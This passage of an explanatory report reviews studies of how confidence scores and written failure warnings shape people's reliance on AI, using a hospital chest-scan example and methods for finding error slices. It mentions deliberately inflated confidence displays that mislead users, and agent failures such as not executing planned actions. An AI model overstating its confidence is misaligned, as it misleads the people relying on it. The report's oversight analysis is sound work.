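People respond to confidence scores, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose between their own guess and a model's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. Those participants chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the scores made participants' trust better calibrated but did not make their final answers more accurate.

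The formula *n*(*r* − *s*) explains why. Participants were right on 65% of cases and the model on 75%. The model was more accurate at every confidence level, though by less when its confidence was low. So *r* was always smaller than *s*, and nobody could gain by rejecting the model on its doubtful cases. Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which the model did not, but this made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues found the same problem six years later with a much stronger model. On a test set of the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time.

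The 2025 experiment by Li and Steyvers shows what can happen when a confidence score is good enough for people to use it to improve their answers. They had 110 people watch colored dots move down a screen and judge which color was most common. Each participant answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Unaided, participants were correct about 55% of the time. The researchers varied the AI's discrimination (how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones) from group to group.

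| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

In the last row, an AI that was right on only 55% of trials helped people more than most of the AIs that were right on 66%, because its low scores marked almost exactly the answers that were wrong. Even a person who is right half the time does better using their own judgment than accepting an answer that is almost certainly wrong. But that AI's score had an AUC of 0.99, which few real scores reach. With an AUC of 0.76, slightly above the 0.72 of the scanner example, participants gained only two points over those whose AI had a worthless score. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial, which would have helped them work out what the scores meant.

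Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, seem to show a much larger benefit from calibration. In their experiment, 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label was "calibrated" and by two points where it was "miscalibrated."

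The researchers used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe a label where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Calibration ordinarily describes many answers taken together, and a well-calibrated score of 70% is attached to many right answers and many wrong ones. A system that labeled all its right answers "high" and all its wrong ones "low" would have perfect discrimination, which is much more than a low ECE requires.

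Every participant also saw accurate and misleading labels mixed together, without knowing which were which. Of the 15 high or low labels, eight pointed the right way and seven the wrong way, so the simulated AI's labels were nearly useless overall. The experiment compared the puzzles where the label happened to be right with those where it happened to be wrong. If people tend to follow high labels and ignore low ones, a large gap between the two sets of puzzles is bound to appear. The result is good evidence that people do this, but poor evidence of how many points a hospital would gain by recalibrating its software.

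Participants also rated the advice more useful when the label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). A vendor who judged displays by user satisfaction would have a reason to make them overconfident.

Other studies have found that people respond less to the number. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether an answer was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. An overseer who has just seen the system make two bad mistakes may give little weight to a displayed confidence of 95% on the third case.

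### Learning to correct a biased score

Poor calibration may not matter much if overseers learn from experience that the software is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn this. Its 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a dot-counting task along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Every color had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time. After each of 50 trials, participants immediately found out whether they had judged correctly.

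| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for a confidence score that was consistently too high or too low, and ended up doing as well as those who saw an unbiased score. A reversed scale, on which high confidence meant a wrong answer, was much harder to correct for. By the later trials, 44% of the people who saw it had still not reached 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. They had apparently stopped taking high confidence as a sign of a right answer but never learned that the scale was reversed.

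This is encouraging for designers whose score discriminates well but is badly calibrated. However, the scores in the experiment discriminated very well, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The training was also better than most overseers are likely to get. A radiologist who accepts "no pneumothorax" learns that it was wrong only if the patient gets worse and somebody traces the problem back to the scan. If it was right, she will usually hear nothing. She is more likely to learn whether the AI was right about scans she doubted, because she orders another test for those.

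Errors are also rarer in a hospital. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. With software that is right 90% of the time, a radiologist would need to find out the correct answer for about 250 scans to see as many. What she learned could then become out of date if the vendor released an update, or if she moved to a hospital where the same score means something else, as with the second sepsis model.

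A hospital could supply the missing feedback by showing its radiologists past scans with known answers, including many that the software got wrong. Fifty scans might be enough for them to learn to correct for a simple bias, if the laboratory result carries over. But the hospital also needs these scans to measure calibration, and it could use them to correct the score so that radiologists don't have to learn the correction.

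### Percentages, frequencies and words

Cao and colleagues compared ways of displaying the same score. They asked 50 people, most of them young and well educated, to judge whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer. Participants answered alone, saw the answer of an AI that was right on 12 of the 15, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no confidence score. Two groups saw a percentage, either raw or recalibrated. The fourth saw the recalibrated score as a frequency, which told them how many of 100 similar images the AI would call benign and how many of those would really be benign.

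Only the frequency group became more likely to switch to the AI's answer as its confidence rose. Recalibrating the percentage made no detectable difference. This favors stating confidence as a frequency. Zhang and colleagues' "times out of 10" message had a similar effect on people's choices, but they did not compare it with a percentage.

However, frequencies did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong and contradicted a participant's first answer, people in the frequency group switched to the wrong answer 12 times out of 21, compared with 8 out of 18 for people who saw no confidence number. These numbers are too small to show a difference, but one image suggests why a better format might not help. The AI judged a cancer to be benign with a raw confidence of 94%, while 86% of participants had correctly identified it on their own. People who relied more on the AI's confidence in that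 case were more likely to abandon a correct answer.

Words are easier to read than either. Fregosi and colleagues chose "high," "medium" and "low" partly because people interpret percentages differently. Some earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. But "high" doesn't show what the radiologist most needs to know, which is whether the software is likely to beat her own 85% accuracy. A designer could print the word with a number, as in "High: right about 95 times in 100 on scans like this." Vague wording seems a poor substitute, since *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also reports that hedged language made people less likely to accept AI answers without making their decisions more accurate.

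Rain forecasts make a good test of percentages because most people have years of practice with them. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people the forecast chance of rain on each of 20 days and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Some saw the raw scores of the rain model and others saw the recalibrated ones. Recalibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. The researchers had more success with a further correction based on prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities and outcomes. It describes the weight a person gives to a stated probability *p* as

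*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

With γ = 0.71, the value used for American participants, people treat a stated 90% about as they should treat 79%. For them to act as if the chance were 90%, the display would have to show about 97%. People's decisions followed scores adjusted in this direction more closely than they followed any other version, both in the rain experiment and in a second one on loans. Their stated trust in the model did not change.

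This doesn't clearly show that people made better decisions, though. The researchers measured how closely people's choices tracked the forecast, and a cautious person may have good reason to cancel a picnic at 30%. The display would also mislead anyone who took 97% literally or used it to decide whether to read a scan.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that exaggerating the confidence shown with advice can make people's final answers more accurate. They tested inflated scores on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. People who saw the inflated scores generally gained more from the advice, especially on the two tasks where the advice was right about 90% of the time. In a repeat with British participants, inflating the scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on dating paintings and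 1.7 on recognizing cities.

The likely explanation is that people had been relying on the advice too little. In the researchers' earlier data, people left their answer unchanged about half the time, although the advice was usually better than their own judgment. Any push toward following it would have helped them, but not people who already followed it too much. The participants were not experts and had no chance to discover over time that the scores were inflated. The researchers acknowledge that their display can mislead people and don't recommend it for practical use. In a hospital, inflating the number would also remove its main advantage over a word, which is that a radiologist can compare it with her own accuracy.

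Language models can give a more detailed display, with a separate score for each part of a long answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was unsure of. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

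More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those shown no uncertainty information. Those who saw scores for each reasoning step did not agree more often, but they checked less, opening links on about 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web on about 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

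The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The drop in checking should still be a concern for designers. A neat diagram of the model's uncertainty may make readers feel that the checking is already done. In a hospital, this would mean fewer of the investigations that catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

### The case for keeping the number

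A confidence score takes little work to obtain because many models produce one while computing an answer, whereas somebody has to discover a failure mode, write it down and keep it up to date. The score is also specific to the case. A warning about portable scanners applies to all 200 portable scans, including the 140 that the software reads correctly. A good score could rank those scans from most to least doubtful, and it could flag some of the 40 errors on ordinary scans, which the warning doesn't cover.

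People also seem to like numbers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people visual puzzles and showed some of them an AI's estimated probability for every possible answer. These participants rated the display clearer than other participants rated written explanations or heat maps. They also solved 60.5% of the puzzles, the most of any group, although the differences between the groups with AI help were not significant. But on logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities were no more accurate (47.0%) than people who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%).

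The same experiment suggests that the confidence number was more useful for dividing work between the AI and people than as advice to a person looking at a single puzzle. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of the people who had seen probabilities and applied a simple rule to them retrospectively. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Most of the gain came from cases where people had rejected a correct AI answer. Because the calculation is retrospective and rests on only 20 people, a new experiment might not find as large a gain.

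Sorting cases requires scores that can be compared across cases, which provenance notes and written warnings don't provide. Suppose the radiologist has time to read only 200 of 1,000 scans. If she picks them at random, she replaces answers that are right 90% of the time with her own, which are right 85% of the time, and the total number of correct answers falls from 900 to about 890. If the software displays 95% for 800 scans and 70% for the other 200, and she reads those 200, the total rises to 930. She doesn't have to interpret a percentage or remember a warning, because the worklist can put the low-scoring scans at the top. But she can't tell from the scores that those scans all came from the same scanner, so she has no reason to ask for it to be fixed.

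## Finding failure modes and stating them usefully

To learn that the doubtful scans came from the same scanner, somebody has to examine the software's errors for what they have in common. The hospital first collects cases with known answers, groups the errors by features people can recognize, and uses an algorithm to search for groups nobody thought of. It then confirms the likely groups on new cases. Finally, it writes a statement for each group and sets a date to test it again.

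### Collecting and sorting the errors

The cases should come from outside the system's training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there say little about new cases. The hospital needs scans from its own wards, with the correct answer for each taken from another source, such as a later CT. It should also collect users' reports, which can describe failures that no test set contained, as *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) notes. But these reports alone can't give an error rate, because nobody reports the cases the software got right.

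The hospital can then sort its cases into groups by attributes in the record, such as scanner, ward, hour and the patient's position. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which groups are worth telling people about. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall in the group, which is different from the coverage of a system that withholds answers. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the thousand-scan example, portable scans account for 60 of the 100 errors, so their coverage is 60% and their error ratio is 60/140, or 0.43.

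Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, which is one wrong answer in three, so the portable scans would fall just short of it. They add that the cutoff should depend on the stakes, and the hospital can work out its own. A radiologist who is right on 85% of scans would improve accuracy by taking over any group where the software is wrong on more than 15% of scans, an error ratio of about 0.18.

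Better systems may have fewer failure modes to report. On school math problems grouped by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the 0.5 cutoff, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

### Growing a tree on the errors

Sorting by hand finds only the groups somebody thought to check. When the records have columns, a decision tree can search more widely. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) concedes that trees are not the most sophisticated tool for this, but people can easily read the results. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, offers a tree search of this kind. A basic version works like this:

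1. Mark each case by whether the system was right or wrong. The tree learns to predict this mark, not the diagnosis.
2. Try every yes-or-no question the columns allow, and measure how well each one separates errors from right answers. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of errors in a group. It is zero when a group is all right or all wrong.
3. Split the cases by the best question, then repeat the search within each part.
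4. Stop after a few questions, or when the groups get small. The answers that lead to a group are its description.

For all 1,000 scans, *p* is 0.10 and the impurity is 0.180. Splitting by scanner gives an impurity of 0.420 for the 200 portable scans and 0.095 for the other 800, a weighted average of 0.160. Splitting by the patient's sex would leave the average at about 0.180 if the errors were evenly spread, so the tree splits by scanner first. Suppose it then splits the portable scans by whether the patient was lying down.

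| Group | Scans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scanner | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Portable scanner, sitting up | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Portable scanner, lying down | 120 | 50 | 42% |

If the radiologist is right on 85% of each kind, she should take over only the last group. She would then read 120 scans instead of 200, and the total number of right answers would be 932 instead of 930.

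Real errors are often less tidy. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to predict when a model of Californians' incomes would be wrong. The model was right about 80% of new people but 90% of the people in its training data, which the researchers also used to train the tree. They first had to balance the numbers of right and wrong answers, since a tree can score 90% on such data by never predicting an error. Their best tree distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones with 66% accuracy.

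Trees can also work on images if something first turns the pixels into features. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) counted a group of images as a failure mode only if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above its class's average and it contained more than 20% of that class's errors. With a model trained to be robust, trees of one or three levels found such a group in at least 78.7% of 1,000 image classes.

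### Searching images that have no labels

Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet, and those patients need the diagnosis most. A decision tree can't find this group if no column records the drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built *Domino*, a slice-discovery method, for such cases. It looks for unlabeled groups of data, or slices, on which a model does badly.

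Domino begins by turning each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses a model trained on images paired with text, so an image and a phrase that describes it get similar numbers. It then sorts the cases into slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, true answer and system answer, and a case belongs to slice *j* in proportion to

P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(true answer | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> × P(system's answer | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>

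If γ were zero, Domino would group images that look alike. Raising γ makes it group images on which the system also made the same kind of mistake.

Domino names a slice by averaging the slice's embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picking the closest phrase from a long list. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a slice of missed collapsed lungs might just be "collapsed lung."

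Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 setups where they knew of a group on which the model did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. They warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security, which seems fair because Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known groups.

IntegrAI, from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), looks for regions where people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should follow it. This suits the hospital, because the radiologist needs no warning about a group of cases she already reads for herself. But IntegrAI requires records of when people followed the AI and how well they did alone.

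A language model then describes each region, and the algorithm looks for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside it that don't. In one example, the first description, "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather," left out that the roads were empty. After the algorithm supplied a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model revised its description, and one round later it described a "clear and uncongested highway."

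### What newer methods add

Domino's phrases come from a separate model, so they may describe how the images look rather than what went wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a model that first predicts concepts people have named, such as "medium size" or "lake," and bases its answer on them. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by those concepts, and ranks the groups so that a person can review the most consistent ones first.

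One test of CB-SLICE used bird photographs on which models were known to mistake land birds over water for waterbirds. The model got about 80% of the land birds over water right, so most warnings about that group would have flagged correct answers. CB-SLICE traced one cluster of errors to the model wrongly judging the bird to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

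About eight of the ten images CB-SLICE placed most firmly in a slice belonged to the known group, compared with six or seven for Domino. But CB-SLICE needs concept labels and a model built around them. A hospital with a vendor's closed product would find Domino easier to use, because Domino needs only the system's answers.

Other new methods address language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds each question together with a description of what was wrong with the answer, so the clusters reflect the kind of mistake as well as the topic. *ProbeAgent* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It reports 536 failure descriptions drawn from 1,244 failures. Examples include planning an action without executing it and continuing research without delivering a file. An overseer could check for either of these, but the average description covers just over two failures, so the full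 list is more useful to a developer than to someone approving an agent's work.

More elaborate methods don't always produce better descriptions. Stringham and colleagues tested how well several methods recovered known failure patterns, scoring each from 1 to 5. One method was to give a language model all the errors and ask what they had in common, which scored between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the data. IntegrAI, a more elaborate method, scored between 2.4 and 3.3. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important.

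### Twelve errors in forty cases

Many of the possible failure modes these methods identify are not real. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of images and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested each description on a new sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy there was at least 20 points lower than usual. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for a second method called PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors.

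A description that fitted its images well was no more likely to be correct, probably because these algorithms select for errors. A slice may include 20 images of trains in snow that the detector missed and leave out a hundred that it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, which then need testing on all the cases that fit the description. The hospital would take the next 40 portable scans, regardless of the software's answers, and find the correct answer for each.

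Suppose the software is wrong on 12 of the 40. The error rate is 30%, but another 40 scans would give a somewhat different figure. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.30, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Its lower end is above the radiologist's own error rate of 15%, so 40 scans are just enough to show that she should take over.

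| Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Clearly above the radiologist's 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 14.5% to 51.9% | No |
| 12 of 40 | 18.1% to 45.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| 60 of 200 | 24.1% to 36.7% | Yes |

This calculation assumes the hospital tested one group it had chosen beforehand. Suppose it instead tests 50 groups, and the software is no worse on any of them. At the 5% significance level, each group has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, so the hospital should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false discoveries. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. A tree or a clustering algorithm may compare far more than 50 groups without showing the user how many.

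The hospital could demand stronger evidence for each group, for example by dividing the 5% by 50, but it would then miss more real failures. Chung and colleagues use a less strict method called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a budget for false discoveries and each discovery restores some of it. They also require the difference to be large, because in a big enough dataset even a trivial one is statistically significant.

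Fresh data make this much easier. The hospital can search its old scans however it likes, then test only the best five candidates on new ones. Even if none of the five were real failure modes, it would expect only 0.25 false discoveries. The new scans also provide a better error rate to report. The rate from the old scans tends to be too high, since a group with an unlucky run of errors is more likely to become a candidate.

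### Writing the statement

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recommend statements that are actionable, simple, and limited to behavior that is common or has serious consequences. To act on such a statement, an overseer has to recognize the condition, know which way the system errs, and know what to do instead. For example, the overseer might need to recognize a portable scan and know that nearly all the system's errors on portable scans are missed pneumothoraces.

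| What the overseer needs | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "On some lower-quality images," | "On scans from the portable scanner," |
| The direction of the error | "performance may be reduced." | "this system misses air around the lung. About 3 in 10 of its 'no pneumothorax' answers are wrong." |
| What to do instead | "Use clinical judgment." | "Read the image yourself before accepting that answer. If you can't tell, order a CT." |

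With the weak version, the radiologist has to decide what counts as lower quality. She also doesn't know which answers to doubt, so she may reject the software's positive findings, which are mostly right.

Behzad and colleagues worried that a whole tree would overwhelm people, so they showed only the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals," without the condition that made those individuals similar. This is easy to read, but it works like a confidence score. A user who has information about the person that the model lacks can't tell whether it matters.

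A condition that is clear to its author may be unclear to others. In Johnson and colleagues' study, three people described each group of images, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the groups. Stringham and colleagues found signs that people applied failure descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly fit. Before using a statement, the hospital could ask two radiologists to mark which of 50 scans the statement covers, and rewrite it if they disagree.

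Often the software can check the condition itself. If the image file records which scanner was used, the software can show the statement only on portable scans. Cabrera and colleagues note that people begin to ignore messages they see continuously, which is another reason to leave it off the other 800 scans.

### Simple boundaries and a retest date

Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier research by Bansal and others, which found that people work best with a system whose errors are simple to define and predictable. People have few conditions to remember when the errors are simple to define, and they can learn predictable errors from a few examples because the same kind of case fails every time.

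Because the portable scans are only moderately predictable, a radiologist who checks five of them has a 17% chance (0.7<sup>5</sup>) of finding no errors, and she might conclude that the warning is wrong. The two-part rule from the tree, portable scanner and lying down, would save her 80 readings, but she would have to remember both parts. The two-part rule is a good choice if the software can detect both conditions. Otherwise, the plain scanner rule may work better.

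Boundaries also move when the vendor updates the software. Suppose an update raises the software's accuracy on portable scans to 95%, but the old warning stays up. The radiologist, who is right on 85% of them, keeps reading all 200 herself and gets 200 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 20 fewer right than the software would. The statement should carry a date, such as "Tested November 2026. Retest by May 2027 or after any update." A new scanner or a different mix of patients should also prompt a retest.

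However, an update doesn't always fix a failure. *ProbeAgent* found that some errors persisted after a change of model or harness (the software through which the model acts). The hospital should keep the warning until new cases show that it no longer applies.

### Why not simply fix the failure?

A developer who can fix a failure quickly should do so. But according to Cabrera and colleagues, practitioners have told researchers that fixing one problem often made the model fail in unrelated ways. The training data for a fix can also be expensive or hard to find, and the hospital can't retrain a vendor's software. Even when a repair is planned, people keep using the system in the meantime, as pilots did while Boeing put off repairing its alert.

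A vendor might publish a warning and then stop working on the problem. Retest dates also help here, because a warning that still holds after three retests is good evidence that the problem hasn't been fixed.

### Failures nobody has found yet

A list of known failures doesn't cover the unknown ones, and it may lead people to trust the system in every case that carries no warning. In the hospital, those cases would include the 40 errors on ordinary scans. The simplest precaution is to print the remaining error rate too: "On other scans, this system is wrong about 1 time in 20, for reasons we have not identified."

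Developers can also estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases tested. If 12 types of error each turned up once in 1,000 scans, about 1.2% of future scans should show a new type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this probability that remains valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing.

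They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of future sessions would show a new type of failure. Only about 15% of sessions contained any failure, so a 10% bound is weak reassurance for that much testing. The objection is therefore strong for systems that fail in hundreds of ways, but weaker for software whose errors are concentrated in a few conditions, where the bound should fall sooner.

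The bound also counts a rare fatal failure the same as a trivial one. It applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones or differ from them in a known way, so the hospital would still need a way to notice a case unlike any it has tested.

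## What happens when people are told how a system fails

Suppose the hospital has confirmed on new cases that its software does badly on portable scans, and now prints a warning beside each one. The result depends on how the radiologist responds. She may override the software more often on portable scans, as the hospital intended. She may also rely on it more on ordinary scans, because those have no warning. Or she may start to distrust the software in general.

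In the thousand-scan example, the software is right on 95% of ordinary scans and 70% of portable ones, while the radiologist is right on 85% of both. Suppose that before the warning she picked 300 scans more or less at random to read herself and accepted the software's answer on the rest.

| What the radiologist does | Ordinary scans right (of 800) | Portable scans right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
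| Before the warning: reads 300 scans picked at random | 736 | 149 | 885 |
| Reads every portable scan, and as many ordinary ones as before | 736 | 170 | 906 |
| Reads every portable scan, and accepts every answer on ordinary ones | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| Distrusts the software and reads everything | 680 | 170 | 850 |

The best outcome adds 45 right answers, 24 of them on ordinary scans, which the warning doesn't cover. If she comes to distrust the system in general, she gets 35 fewer right. Experiments have found signs of all three changes.

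### Warnings about groups of cases

In a study of 225 online workers, Cabrera and colleagues tested warnings about groups of cases where an AI often fails. Each worker did one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. They judged 30 cases either alone, with the AI's answers, or with both the answers and the warnings. The AI was a mock-up whose errors the researchers had planned. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another.

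In the bird task, the weak groups were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. In the review task, they were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People in the warning condition saw a line of text beside each of these cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance."

People with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than unaided people on hotel reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). On birds they were also more accurate than the AI. The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and people with the AI could spot its errors without a warning.

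These comparisons combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of having an AI at all. Isolating the effect of the warnings requires comparing people who saw the AI's answers with warnings to people who saw the answers alone. The overall difference between these groups was not significant in any of the three tasks. But each group had only about 25 people, and the intervals were 16 points wide, so a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected.

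The woodpecker result is the best evidence that a warning can lead people to override an AI's wrong answers. Without a warning, people followed the AI when it confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, and they did worse than people who had no AI. People who got the warning did better than those who saw only the AI's answers, because they could tell the two birds apart themselves.

On the weak groups of hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. This is odd, because a review could only be genuine or fake. If an AI is right on 20% of such reviews, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepted it on the others would have got 26 of 30 right. Accepting every answer would have given 22, and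 on average participants in every condition did worse than that. People evidently don't think of reversing a bad answer, so a warning should say which answer is more likely. (A developer who knew the error rate was 80% would simply reverse the output.)

Most of the gain on hotel reviews came from the 20 ordinary cases, which had no warnings. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected this. They conclude that people relied on the AI more for unflagged cases when other cases had warnings, and they call this the more consistent of the two effects. They attribute it to an AI seeming more dependable once its common errors belong to a few well-defined groups.

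The evidence for this is suggestive at best. On the ordinary reviews, people who had the AI with warnings beat unaided people by 10 to 31 points, and people who had the AI without warnings beat unaided people by 3 to 24 points, so the two ranges overlap heavily. On the ordinary bird cases, the warnings made no significant difference. People in the experiment also had an unusual reason to welcome an explanation for the AI's errors, because the researchers had told them it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw.

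Relying more on the AI in unflagged cases was also safe in this experiment, because seven of its eight errors were in the flagged groups. In the hospital, the warning covers 60 of the 100 errors, and the other 40 are among the ordinary scans. There would still be fewer errors if the radiologist stopped rereading ordinary scans at random, because on the 240 she used to read, she made about 36 errors where the software would have made 12. But if she were right on 98% of ordinary scans, stopping would lead to more errors. A hospital should therefore also compare its staff with its software on the cases without warnings.

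The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. They did seem to affect how people learned. In the review task, people with warnings started at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case. A short trial could therefore miss part of the benefit. Some people worked out the failures without being warned. One noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the subtype wrong.

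### Compared with a confidence score

A hospital that already displays a confidence score needs to know whether describing how the system fails works better. Behzad and colleagues came closest to comparing the two directly. They asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, learning after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

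| What people saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The AI's answer, after learning that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than unaided people. Those two groups differed by less than half a case out of 40, which could easily be due to chance. Both averages are slightly above the 80% that people would have scored by accepting every answer.

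The researchers also looked at when people accepted the AI's answers. They had chosen the eight wrong answers so that four had a low number, which hinted at the error, and four had a high one. The next table converts their results into odds of accepting an answer, relative to the odds for people who saw the answer alone. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| The AI's answer | With its confidence | With its accuracy on similar people |
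|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a low number | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high number | 2.79 | 1.88 |

People followed both numbers. This helped them when a wrong answer came with a low number, but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a high one. Behzad and colleagues take the lower figure (1.88, compared with 2.79) as a sign that people calibrate their trust slightly better when they know where the AI is weak. The difference was not significant, so a larger study would have to confirm it.

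The comparison has a more serious limit. The researchers picked only cases where the two numbers agreed, so if the AI's confidence was above 80%, its accuracy on similar people was too. This left out the cases where failure information could add the most. For example, if the hospital's software reports 99% confidence on a portable scan but is right on only 70% of portable scans, the radiologist cannot learn that from the confidence score.

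"Accuracy on similar people" is also a number, shown without the condition that made the people similar. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of number, and a written condition might work better or worse than either. A written condition could mislead people much as a high number did, if they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer was right.

### Admitting faults can raise trust

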